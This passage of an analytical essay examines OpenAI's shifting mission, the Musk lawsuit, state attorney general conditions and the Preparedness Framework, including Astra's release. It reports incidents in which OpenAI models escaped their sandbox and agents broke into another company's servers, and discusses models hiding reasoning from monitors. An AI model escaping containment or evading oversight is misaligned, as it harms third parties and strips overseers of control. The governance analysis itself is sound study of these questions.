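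OpenAI's example of a trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Nobody can forecast AGI to within one percentage point, but a difference that small can determine whether this condition is met. Suppose a forecaster gives a rival a 30% chance of reaching AGI each year if it hasn't already. The chance within two years is 1 − 0.7² = 51%, which meets the condition. At 29% a year, it is 1 − 0.71² = 49.6%, which doesn't.

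"Success" is ambiguous too. If it means being first, three equally matched labs would each have a one-in-three chance even if AGI were certain to arrive within two years. None would meet the better-than-even condition, so the promise would not apply in the kind of close race that worried OpenAI. If success means reaching AGI at all, every lab could meet the condition, and two labs that had made the same promise would each have to stop competing and help the other. OpenAI also kept the commitment flexible by writing that the condition "might be" a "typical" trigger and that it would work out the details case by case.

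A supporter of the promise could reasonably argue that Anthropic now meets its condition, though the evidence is too thin to establish this. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that in mid-2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected that AI might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's own research by March 2028. If Anthropic is progressing at a similar speed, AGI within two years is a serious possibility there too. But doing much of a lab's research is less than outperforming people at most paid work, and the forecast doesn't put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI.

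The charter leaves OpenAI to decide whether its promise to help a rival applies. It names no committee, outside judge or deadline for that decision, and it gives a rival no way to claim the help. The OpenAI Foundation could presumably order the company to keep the promise, but staff and investors could refuse, as they did in 2023. The merger talks with Anthropic that November are the closest OpenAI's directors are known to have come to handing over the lead, and those talks grew out of the crisis over Altman, not a forecast about AGI.

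### Whether the promise still stands

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which repeats the mission but leaves out the earlier promise to assist a competitor. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a competitor.

That goes further than the evidence. Altman didn't withdraw the promise or mention the charter, and OpenAI's website still carried the whole charter, including the promise, in June 2026. The newer principles omit the promise, and neither text has a rule for which one applies if they conflict. This suits OpenAI because it can cite the charter to people who worry about a race and the principles to people who expect it to compete.

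Altman also pledged that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". OpenAI has not said whether the new principles replace its promise to assist a rival that meets the conditions. If Altman meant them to, he broke the transparency pledge in the same document where he made it. If he didn't, OpenAI is still committed to assisting such a rival.

For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Willison noted on 27 April that this clause appeared to have ended. The clause had given a large investor a strong interest in knowing exactly what counted as AGI. Without it, fewer people outside OpenAI have a reason to insist on a definition.

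### Five principles and no ranking

Altman's five principles are numbered, but nothing in the text makes the first more important than the fifth:

- Democratization: OpenAI will resist the concentration of power, give everyone access to AI and support democratic decisions about it.
- Empowerment: people should have wide freedom to use AI for their own goals, while OpenAI minimises harm.
- Universal prosperity: cheap AI and a great deal of computing power should let everyone have an excellent life.
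- Resilience: OpenAI will work with governments, companies and others on the risks that AI creates.
- Adaptability: OpenAI will change its positions as it learns more.

These principles conflict over whether to release the model in the opening example, which gave some useful help with a pathogen. Empowerment and universal prosperity favour releasing it, because people could use it for medicine and science. Resilience favours waiting until society has better defences against pathogens. Under democratization, the lab should not decide alone, though Altman doesn't explain who else should take part. Adaptability could support either choice, depending on what the lab thinks it has learned.

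Two passages come close to setting priorities. Under the principle of empowerment, Altman writes that OpenAI will minimise harm by "erring on the side of caution" when it is unsure, and will loosen restrictions as it gathers evidence. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to loosen a restriction, as the Columbia investigators wanted NASA to do. If OpenAI applied this standard strictly, expert disagreement in the pathogen case would be a reason to delay. But a manager could reply that the experts are certain enough, because the principles don't specify how much uncertainty calls for caution.

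The other passage comes under adaptability. Altman can imagine periods when OpenAI would "have to trade off some empowerment for more resilience", but he is "quite confident" that universal prosperity will remain important. This trade favors caution, which is better for safety than the reverse. However, he doesn't say what would start such a period, who would declare it or how much empowerment OpenAI would give up, so the passage allows the company to be more careful but doesn't require it.

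Some ambiguity is sensible in a document meant to cover many years. A fixed ranking of goals could make OpenAI reject a very useful product because of a tiny risk. The ambiguity does harm when OpenAI must decide on a specific launch and no other rule settles the question. The company's safety framework is meant to provide that rule.

### Human control ahead of superintelligence

Seven months later OpenAI did rank two of its goals. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. *Built for broad benefit* had already said that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control". The November statement is stronger because it accepts that keeping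 control could mean giving up the technology.

Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also proposed requiring each lab to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each threshold. They want limits even on AI that shares human values perfectly, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*).

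To measure capability, they suggest perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words (strictly, pieces of words) that came next. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.125) = 0.25 and the perplexity is 4. A lower score means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

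Perplexity is a precise measure, but it doesn't track what OpenAI wants to protect. Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one hid its reasoning. A limit on perplexity could therefore be a useful early warning, but a lab would still need a separate test of whether people were in control.

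Constantin points out that the statement doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty for violations. Downes (2026) concludes in *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is a fair description of what binds OpenAI today, but it overlooks the value of the ranking. An employee who thinks a future system would escape human control can now quote the chief executive's preference for not building it.

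Altman and Brockman also say it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so their ranking puts control first only once a lab approaches superintelligence, and they don't specify when that is. In *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Kanchwala reports that in September Altman had likewise supported independent auditors and shared standards while saying that pacing AI did not mean stopping innovation.

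OpenAI's view of competition has changed as well. In its 2018 charter, it treated a race between labs as a danger and offered to drop out. In November, Altman and Brockman wrote that competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power, and they asked all the labs to accept the same limits. The new approach doesn't require OpenAI to decide which rival deserves its help, but it works only if rivals agree. OpenAI could have kept its earlier promise without their agreement.

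### Drift or adaptation?

Ebrahim sees the changes up to 2025 as drift. He argues that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety when it deleted both "safely" and the words about financial return from its mission. His best evidence is that the mission on OpenAI's tax form changed once it had converted to a more traditional for-profit company. Without that conversion, the $6.6 billion it raised in late 2024 would have turned into debt. He also cites a report that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team.

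The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* criticises the April text on similar grounds. Altman uses universal prosperity to justify buying huge amounts of computing power while revenue is relatively small. He also equates decentralised power with giving everyone access to AI, which lets OpenAI remain a central provider. Managers have little reason to turn down a purchase when the mission can justify nearly any of them.

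Altman bases his case for adaptation on GPT-2, a 2019 language model. OpenAI was nervous about releasing the model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it) because it didn't know how the release would affect society. Altman now calls this "a misplaced worry". He says the worry led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, releasing models in stages and learning from how people use them. On this view, OpenAI loosened its approach because experience had shown it was too cautious.

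This is good evidence about GPT-2 but weak evidence about its successors. NASA also concluded from experience that foam strikes were survivable, before one led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia. Iterative deployment is safer than NASA's approach if a lab learns from each release about the dangers it will meet next, as it probably does for common problems such as fraud or bad medical advice. It works badly for rare, irreversible harms, because the lab may get no clear warning before a disaster. GPT-2 also doesn't explain why Altman left out the promise to assist a competitor.

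Altman could have made a better argument in the principles for leaving out the commitment to help another project. In 2026 several companies have comparable models, so if OpenAI joined one of them, the others would carry on. In 2018 a single careful project might have pulled far ahead, and helping it would have ended the race. Desmarais reports that Altman also wrote in April that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that nobody should hold it. That belief is another reason not to help one company win.

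The four questions from the opening chapter give different results for the three changes:

- The tax form looks like drift in wording. No new evidence about safety prompted the deletion, it removed constraints and it closely followed a restructuring that investors wanted. State attorneys general could have objected to the restructuring, but Ebrahim found no sign that California's knew about the deletion. The age of the sentence weakens this reading a little, since OpenAI hadn't invented it for investors.
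- The April principles are mixed. They rest partly on experience with earlier releases, and they add a rule of caution while omitting OpenAI's costliest promise. The omission came when Anthropic, the rival most likely to qualify for help, was valued at about as much as OpenAI. Altman alone signed the text, and it mentions no outside approval.
- The November statement looks more like adaptation. It followed a serious incident and would tighten constraints. OpenAI could gain commercially from limits that also slowed its rivals, but it would be slowed too. Since no one has the power to enforce the limits, nobody can yet stop OpenAI from reinterpreting them.

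### What OpenAI did after the words changed

A change in the mission's wording isn't evidence that OpenAI's decisions changed. The mission on the forms for 2022 and 2023 included the word "safely". According to Murati, Altman was untruthful in that period about whether a new model needed a safety review. If she is right, the word gave little protection, so deleting it can't have made much difference.

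OpenAI's clearest sacrifice of time against competitors for the sake of safety came after the deletion. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety work because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In the November statement, OpenAI dates a pause in training and testing to September, also after an escape, and says it came "at a real competitive cost". The two accounts may describe the same pause.

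The pause fits the April principles, in which Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but it fits the charter and most of the tax forms equally well. The incident explains the decision better than the wording of the mission does, because a model that breaks out of its test environment is also a security problem for the business, and OpenAI might have stopped under almost any mission.

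Other decisions suggest commercial motives. OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and took the Pentagon contract in the months before April, and it kept competing with Anthropic afterwards. OpenAI can easily defend each decision as a way to spread AI's benefits or strengthen democracies, so these decisions don't prove that it had abandoned its mission. But this also makes the mission a poor guide to what OpenAI will do next.

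On 5 December 2026, the November statement was five days old, too recent for any decision to have tested it. OpenAI could make it testable by publishing a number for the first limit and the evidence of human control it would require before going further. The hardest test would be reaching that limit while a rival that had never agreed to it kept training.

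## Enforcing OpenAI's mission: the Musk trial and the attorneys general

OpenAI can leave its promises vague partly because it usually judges for itself whether it has kept them. A court or a state attorney general could make that judgement instead and, in principle, decide which goal comes first when safety and profit conflict. Elon Musk asked a federal court to intervene, while the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their powers over charities to bargain with the company.

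### A duty to balance, without weights

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so they must balance profit, the interests of the people they affect and a stated public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets this duty but doesn't say how much each should count. In the opening example, directors could satisfy the duty either by delaying the model because of the pathogen risk or by releasing it because a delay would cost a billion dollars.

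Courts rarely second-guess directors' decisions. Directors meet their duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Owning shares in the company doesn't normally count as a conflict of interest, so a director whose shares would rise in value after a launch can vote for it and still be disinterested.

A Delaware court tested this protection in July 2026, as Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation short of cash, had accepted a deal that let its lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors hadn't searched properly for a better offer. The court dismissed the case, holding that directors of public benefit corporations, unlike those of ordinary corporations,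 don't have to seek the highest price when they sell control.

The ruling allows directors to put a mission ahead of price, but doesn't require it. The same protection would probably cover informed directors who put price first. The stockholders hadn't challenged how MPower's directors weighed the other interests, so the court didn't have to decide what would count as weighing them badly.

Few people can sue over how directors balance profit against public benefit. Directors owe no duty to the public, and only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue. If the company is listed on an exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put the OpenAI nonprofit's 26% stake at $130 billion, which values the company at $500 billion, so stockholders would have needed $10 billion of shares to sue. At Anthropic, which is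 now listed, $2 million is enough. But people who can afford that are more likely to complain about lost profit than about a hasty launch. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that Nevada lets its attorney general sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, while Delaware does not.

Delaware also requires these companies to report to stockholders on their public benefit at least every two years, using facts to show how they performed against set standards. These reports could reduce evaluative ambiguity, but the board chooses the standards.

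### Musk's charitable-trust claim

OpenAI's business sits under a charity, which gave Musk another legal basis for suing. He had co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it between 2016 and 2020. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use them for their intended purpose, and that OpenAI breached the trust by becoming a closed, profit-seeking company. Such a trust requires property, a charitable purpose and a sign that the donor intended to create it, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

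OpenAI (2025) asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to reject the claim without a trial. It argued that Musk had no right to bring the claim and that there was no trust to enforce, partly because he had never identified a specific purpose for his donations. At trial, its lawyers said the donations came with no conditions, The Decoder (2026) reported.

If that defence is right, a charity gains legal protection by describing its goal loosely. Musk therefore needed a narrower commitment than benefiting humanity. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, he named two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. Even the open-source condition left room for interpretation, because OpenAI's founding papers, quoted in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, said it would "seek to open source technology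 for the public benefit when applicable".

An earlier California case involved a more enforceable gift. A donor paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, and specified that the money would go to another medical school if the university didn't meet the conditions. The university took the money but didn't hire a qualified person. A court could check whether the university had met that condition, and it let the donor sue.

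The evidence about Musk's gifts was mixed. In September 2017 he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless his co-founders committed to the nonprofit, and Sam Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Greg Brockman wrote privately that November that if they said they were committed and converted three months later, "then it was a lie". But Musk himself had suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". In 2025 Gonzalez Rogers called the question of whether a trust existed "a toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. In January 2026 she sent the question to a jury.

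The jury never decided whether OpenAI had committed a breach of trust. Musk had three years to sue over one, and he filed in August 2024, so his claim had to date from August 2021 or later. OpenAI said he was too late because it had set up its for-profit company in 2019, and Altman had sent him the proposed terms in 2018. Musk said the breach wasn't complete, or he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, when OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits. But in September 2020 he had written publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

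On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form and never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said after the verdict that OpenAI was a "mission-driven organization", but the jury had made no finding on that either way. Musk said he would appeal.

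The time limit is a particular problem for anyone who wants a court to stop mission drift, because the limit runs from a specific date and drift is gradual. A plaintiff who sues over the first small step may be unable to show much harm, but by the time the change is obvious, the limit may have been running for years.

A win for Musk wouldn't have settled which of OpenAI's goals came first either. He wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone. That could have made money less important at OpenAI, but an order to stay a nonprofit doesn't determine whether to release a risky model. The open-source condition might even have made safety worse, since a company can't recall a dangerous model after publishing it.

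### What OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware

State attorneys general can enforce a nonprofit's mission without having donated to it. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In late 2024 OpenAI planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Not for Private Gain, a coalition of critics, says the plan made the nonprofit a separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety. After pressure from Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed, with conditions, not to object to the restructuring.

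The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out its conditions in numbered clauses, and Delaware's list is similar. The table covers the clauses most relevant to safety.

| Clause | What OpenAI agreed | Ambiguity it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | The business has the nonprofit's mission, publishes the OpenAI charter and can't change the mission without the nonprofit's approval | Mission comprehension: both bodies work from the same words | What the words mean |
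| 8 | On safety and security issues, the business's directors may consider only the mission | Priority: the mission comes before profit | What counts as a safety issue, and how to weigh benefits against risks |
| 9 | The nonprofit's safety committee has "an effective approval right" over the business's safety and security actions | Directive: who decides | Which actions need approval |
| 11 | The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds | Directive: passing the tests doesn't guarantee a launch | When the committee should step in |
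| 10, 14 | The committee's chair and one other director sit only on the nonprofit's board | None directly, but it affects who interprets the mission | How the other directors separate their two roles |
| 17, 18 | The business reports publicly each year on its progress, and both bodies meet the attorney general's office regularly | Evaluative: someone outside can ask questions | Which measures show progress |

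Clause 8 comes closest to supplying the missing priority order. In the pathogen case, a director may not argue that waiting would cost revenue, but may still argue that it would withhold a useful medical tool, because that concerns the mission. A director could also argue that OpenAI needs the revenue to stay ahead of careless rivals, and that staying ahead serves humanity. The clause doesn't rule out this argument, so directors can still consider revenue as a means to the mission. The clause prevents them from weighing stockholders' profit against safety, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between caution and speed.

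The committee's powers also leave some doubt about who has the burden of proof, the issue that mattered so much at NASA. If a launch counts as a safety action under clause 9, it needs the committee's approval, so the people who want to launch must make their case. If it doesn't, the launch goes ahead unless somebody persuades the committee to stop it under clause 11. Under clause 9, the approval right will follow "current practice", which the agreement doesn't describe.

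Both states tied the mission to the charter in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI. Under Delaware's conditions, the business will use the charter's principles to carry out the mission. This strengthens the case that the promise still holds even though Altman's 2026 principles left it out. But California's agreement requires notice only before a change to the mission in the company's legal founding papers, which are separate from the charter, so OpenAI could perhaps rewrite the promise without giving notice.

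The nonprofit can also give up the special shares through which it controls the business. Its board makes that decision, and most of the board's members also direct the business. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The agreement gives Bonta no explicit veto, though he could go to the San Francisco court that handles disputes under the agreement. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that both attorneys general kept the right to go to court. It also quotes Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, calling clause 8 and the committee's power to halt releases "silver linings".

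### The first year under the agreements

Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline for the nonprofit to have a second director who didn't also serve the business. Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimates that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. A constant 4% a year would give 1 − 0.96³ = 11.5% over three years, so he expects the annual risk to rise. He says that joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

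Someone with these estimates will probably interpret "benefit humanity" more cautiously than a director who thinks the risk is negligible. His appointment could therefore change OpenAI's decisions even if its mission and rules stay the same, but the next appointment could change them back.

A year after the agreements, critics of the restructuring published the *OpenAI Report Card*. It is an advocacy document, and some of its claims hold up better than others:

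- It says nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the business's board, and that OpenAI met the minimum requirement "but not the intent". Delaware asked for two directors who serve only the nonprofit, and Christiano and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, make two. California's clause 14 says that one "current" director besides the chair would serve only the nonprofit. If "current" means a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't qualify. The report card doesn't raise this and treats the requirement as met.
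- It says the agreement requires the nonprofit to staff and resource the safety committee properly. No clause says so. Clause 13 entitles the nonprofit to staff and services from the business that it reasonably needs, which the committee could presumably use, but that is a right to ask for help.
- It says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams "since" it dropped safety from its mission statement. At least two of them closed in 2024, before the restructuring. The card's own longer account spreads the closures over about two years.
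- It says Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements. Clause 16 requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies without defining them, and clause 8 wouldn't apply unless the contract were a safety matter.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's servers. According to the report card, the California attorney general's office is investigating.

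That incident led to a dispute over who may talk to outsiders about safety. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By 2 October the press was reporting that they might have shared sensitive material with an outside safety organisation, as in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). A week later OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

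The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak says it was his job to talk to METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July incident, but the company objected to how he did it. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

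Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the researchers shared or how sharing it broke the rules, so outsiders can't tell whether the policies were as clear as the company claims.

The agreements don't resolve the dispute. Clause 8 binds the business's directors and the safety committee, but it doesn't mention managers who dismiss staff. If OpenAI treats a dismissal as a personnel matter, it can consider ordinary business interests. Yet the safety committee, which can halt any release, depends on employees to tell it about problems, and the three researchers say they fear that the way OpenAI spoke about their dismissals has discouraged open disagreement.

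### Whether money explains more than wording

If financial pressure determines what labs do, better clauses will have little effect. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the process in which public companies gradually give up their social commitments even when many shareholders care about them. The Harvard Law Review chapter named after the phrase explains how this happens.

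Suppose a bidder offers a shareholder $1,000 more than the market price and plans to scrap the company's safety work. The shareholder would pay $50,000 to save that work, but has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of casting the deciding vote. Refusing the offer is worth $0.50 to the shareholder (50,000 ÷ 100,000) and means giving up $1,000, so even a conscientious shareholder may sell. Boards that want to keep control anticipate such bids and cut the safety work themselves. Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

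Neither cause fits OpenAI or Anthropic well. A foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and Anthropic's founders and trust have a lot of power over its board, so a hostile buyer couldn't easily take over either company. After the MPower ruling, directors of public benefit corporations should also no longer think they must maximise profit. If these labs drift, the pressure must come mainly from elsewhere, such as the "superstakeholders" who prevailed in OpenAI's 2023 board dispute.

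The chapter also points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no beneficiaries who could sue its trustees for neglecting its purpose. Anthropic's legal advisers said that the company could sue, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. Stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but they would be unlikely to sue trustees who allowed an unsafe, profitable launch. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, answers to attorneys general who can take it to court. When the chapter appeared in 2025, Anthropic's trustees served one-year terms and elected one another. According to the chapter, people with such short terms are unlikely to identify with the company as owners do, which research on foundation-owned firms suggests is valuable.

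Lévesque doubts that legal form matters at all, arguing that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". OpenAI changed its legal form because it needed more money, so it is hard to separate the effects of the new form from the effects of that need. This makes the change a weak test of Lévesque's claim.

"Any" is too strong. Several decisions cost a lab money or time:

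- Anthropic held back its first version of Claude before the trust elected any directors, so the founders' beliefs explain this better than the company's structure does.
- Anthropic refused the US military unrestricted use of its models. Nothing public shows that the trust had a part in the refusal, which may also have helped Anthropic's reputation.
- OpenAI paused training in 2026 after a model escaped its test environment, though it had business reasons to do this as well.
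- OpenAI gave up its plan to free the business from the nonprofit. This is the best evidence that law matters, because two officials with the power to sue had pressed for the change. Investors still got a more conventional company, in which Microsoft's stake was worth $135 billion.

The safety committee's two requests to delay models are the clearest case of a body using its formal authority over safety, though what OpenAI lost as a result is unknown.

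These examples are consistent with a weaker version of Lévesque's claim, since the labs have accepted limited losses for safety or principle but none has stopped competing for customers and capital. Amoral drift is also a tendency over years, so a few sacrifices don't refute it. If it is happening at OpenAI, the committee's delays should become rarer and shorter as the company needs more money, even though the models are becoming more dangerous. Outsiders could check this if OpenAI published the date, reason and length of each delay, but neither state's conditions expressly require it to.

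## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: turning a mission into rules

OpenAI's agreement with California lets the nonprofit's safety committee halt a model even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Those thresholds come from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. The framework is OpenAI's main attempt to reduce directive ambiguity. It replaces "benefits all of humanity" with instructions that staff can apply to a particular model.

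### From a test result to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability under the framework: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks a capability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

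Each tracked capability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High model significantly worsens an existing danger, while a Critical one creates a danger without precedent. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful" help with creating a known threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 could give them. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat without human help.

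A decision goes through five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and report the results. OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study.
3. If the model has crossed it, staff write a second report on safeguards, and the group judges whether these "sufficiently minimize" the risk.
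4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, accepts or rejects the group's recommendation.
5. The board's safety committee oversees the decision, and the board can reverse it.

A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too.

In the pathogen case from the opening chapter, the framework narrows the question from what benefits humanity to whether the model gives a novice meaningful help. This is progress, because staff now know which experiment to run. But suppose 5% of novices succeed with the tools of 2021 and 8% succeed with the model. One adviser could call the difference meaningful and another could disagree, and the framework sets no threshold for settling the disagreement. The chief executive appoints the advisers for one-year terms and can decide without them.

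### What OpenAI changed in 2025

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. The table compares the two versions.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked dangers | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
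| Release rule | Risk must be "medium" or lower after safeguards | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Testing during development | Whenever effective computing power more than doubles, among other times | If OpenAI forecasts a severe risk before release |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outside testers take part if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and they are available |
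| Safety drills | At least once a year | A lower priority |
| Rivals' unsafe models | No provision | OpenAI can reduce its safeguards under certain conditions |

The newer release rule is vaguer, but the older one had a serious fault. Staff were supposed to repeat the same capability tests after adding safeguards. A model that refused to answer the test questions would look safe, even if an attacker could easily get round its refusals. Since 2025, staff have had to work out the ways harm could happen and test each safeguard against them. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this structure more sensible, but criticizes OpenAI for not specifying how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

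OpenAI also made one threshold easier to reach. In 2023, one of the two ways for a model to qualify as Critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which is close to impossible. The 2025 wording is "in many hardened real-world critical systems".

OpenAI removed persuasion from the list because it decided that persuasion didn't fit the definition of severe harm. It said it would deal with the problem through its usage policies and by investigating misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society must deal with much of the problem but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. OpenAI has since included "harmful manipulation" as a risk category in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European rules.

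The 2025 revision therefore adapts some rules and loosens others. Better safeguard tests and a more realistic cyber threshold serve the framework's original purpose. Making outside checks optional and giving drills a lower priority save time, but OpenAI gave little evidence that the checks or drills had been useless.

### When a rival takes more risk

OpenAI added the clause on rivals in 2025. If another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and then meet three conditions:

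- The change doesn't "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to prove this.

A sensible argument for the clause is that if terrorists can already get the same help from a rival's model, strict safeguards at OpenAI inconvenience honest users and prevent little harm. But the conditions protect the public least when the rival is most careless. Suppose a rival's safeguards fail against 60% of attacks and OpenAI normally accepts a 5% failure rate. The third condition would let OpenAI accept a 59% failure rate. The first condition might not prevent this, because the worse the rival's safeguards are, the less OpenAI's model adds to the danger.

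The clause could also weaken standards across the industry if other labs copied it. Each could truthfully say that it added little to the existing risk, though the additions would accumulate.

Rivals can affect a decision even if OpenAI never uses this clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't have to announce that judgement publicly, so outsiders may not know how much a rival's carelessness contributed to a launch.

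### "Halt further development"

The framework got its hardest test in August 2026. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, was Critical in cybersecurity. For such a model, the 2025 framework tells staff to "halt further development" until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The clause has at least two reasonable readings:

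- On a strict reading, all work that makes Astra more capable stops, and OpenAI must add a general Critical standard to the framework before going on. The 2025 version describes safeguards only for High models. Astra could not be released until OpenAI had filled that gap.
- On a lenient reading, only work without adequate protection stops, and OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards once it has decided what this particular model needs. Astra could be released as soon as the company judged those safeguards sufficient.

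OpenAI's actions fit the lenient reading. On 7 August it paused only the Astra activities that didn't meet its new security requirements. On 28 August it restarted a large training run it had held back. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical and called its safeguards sufficient for release, but didn't mention the halt clause.

The release began two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a smaller group.

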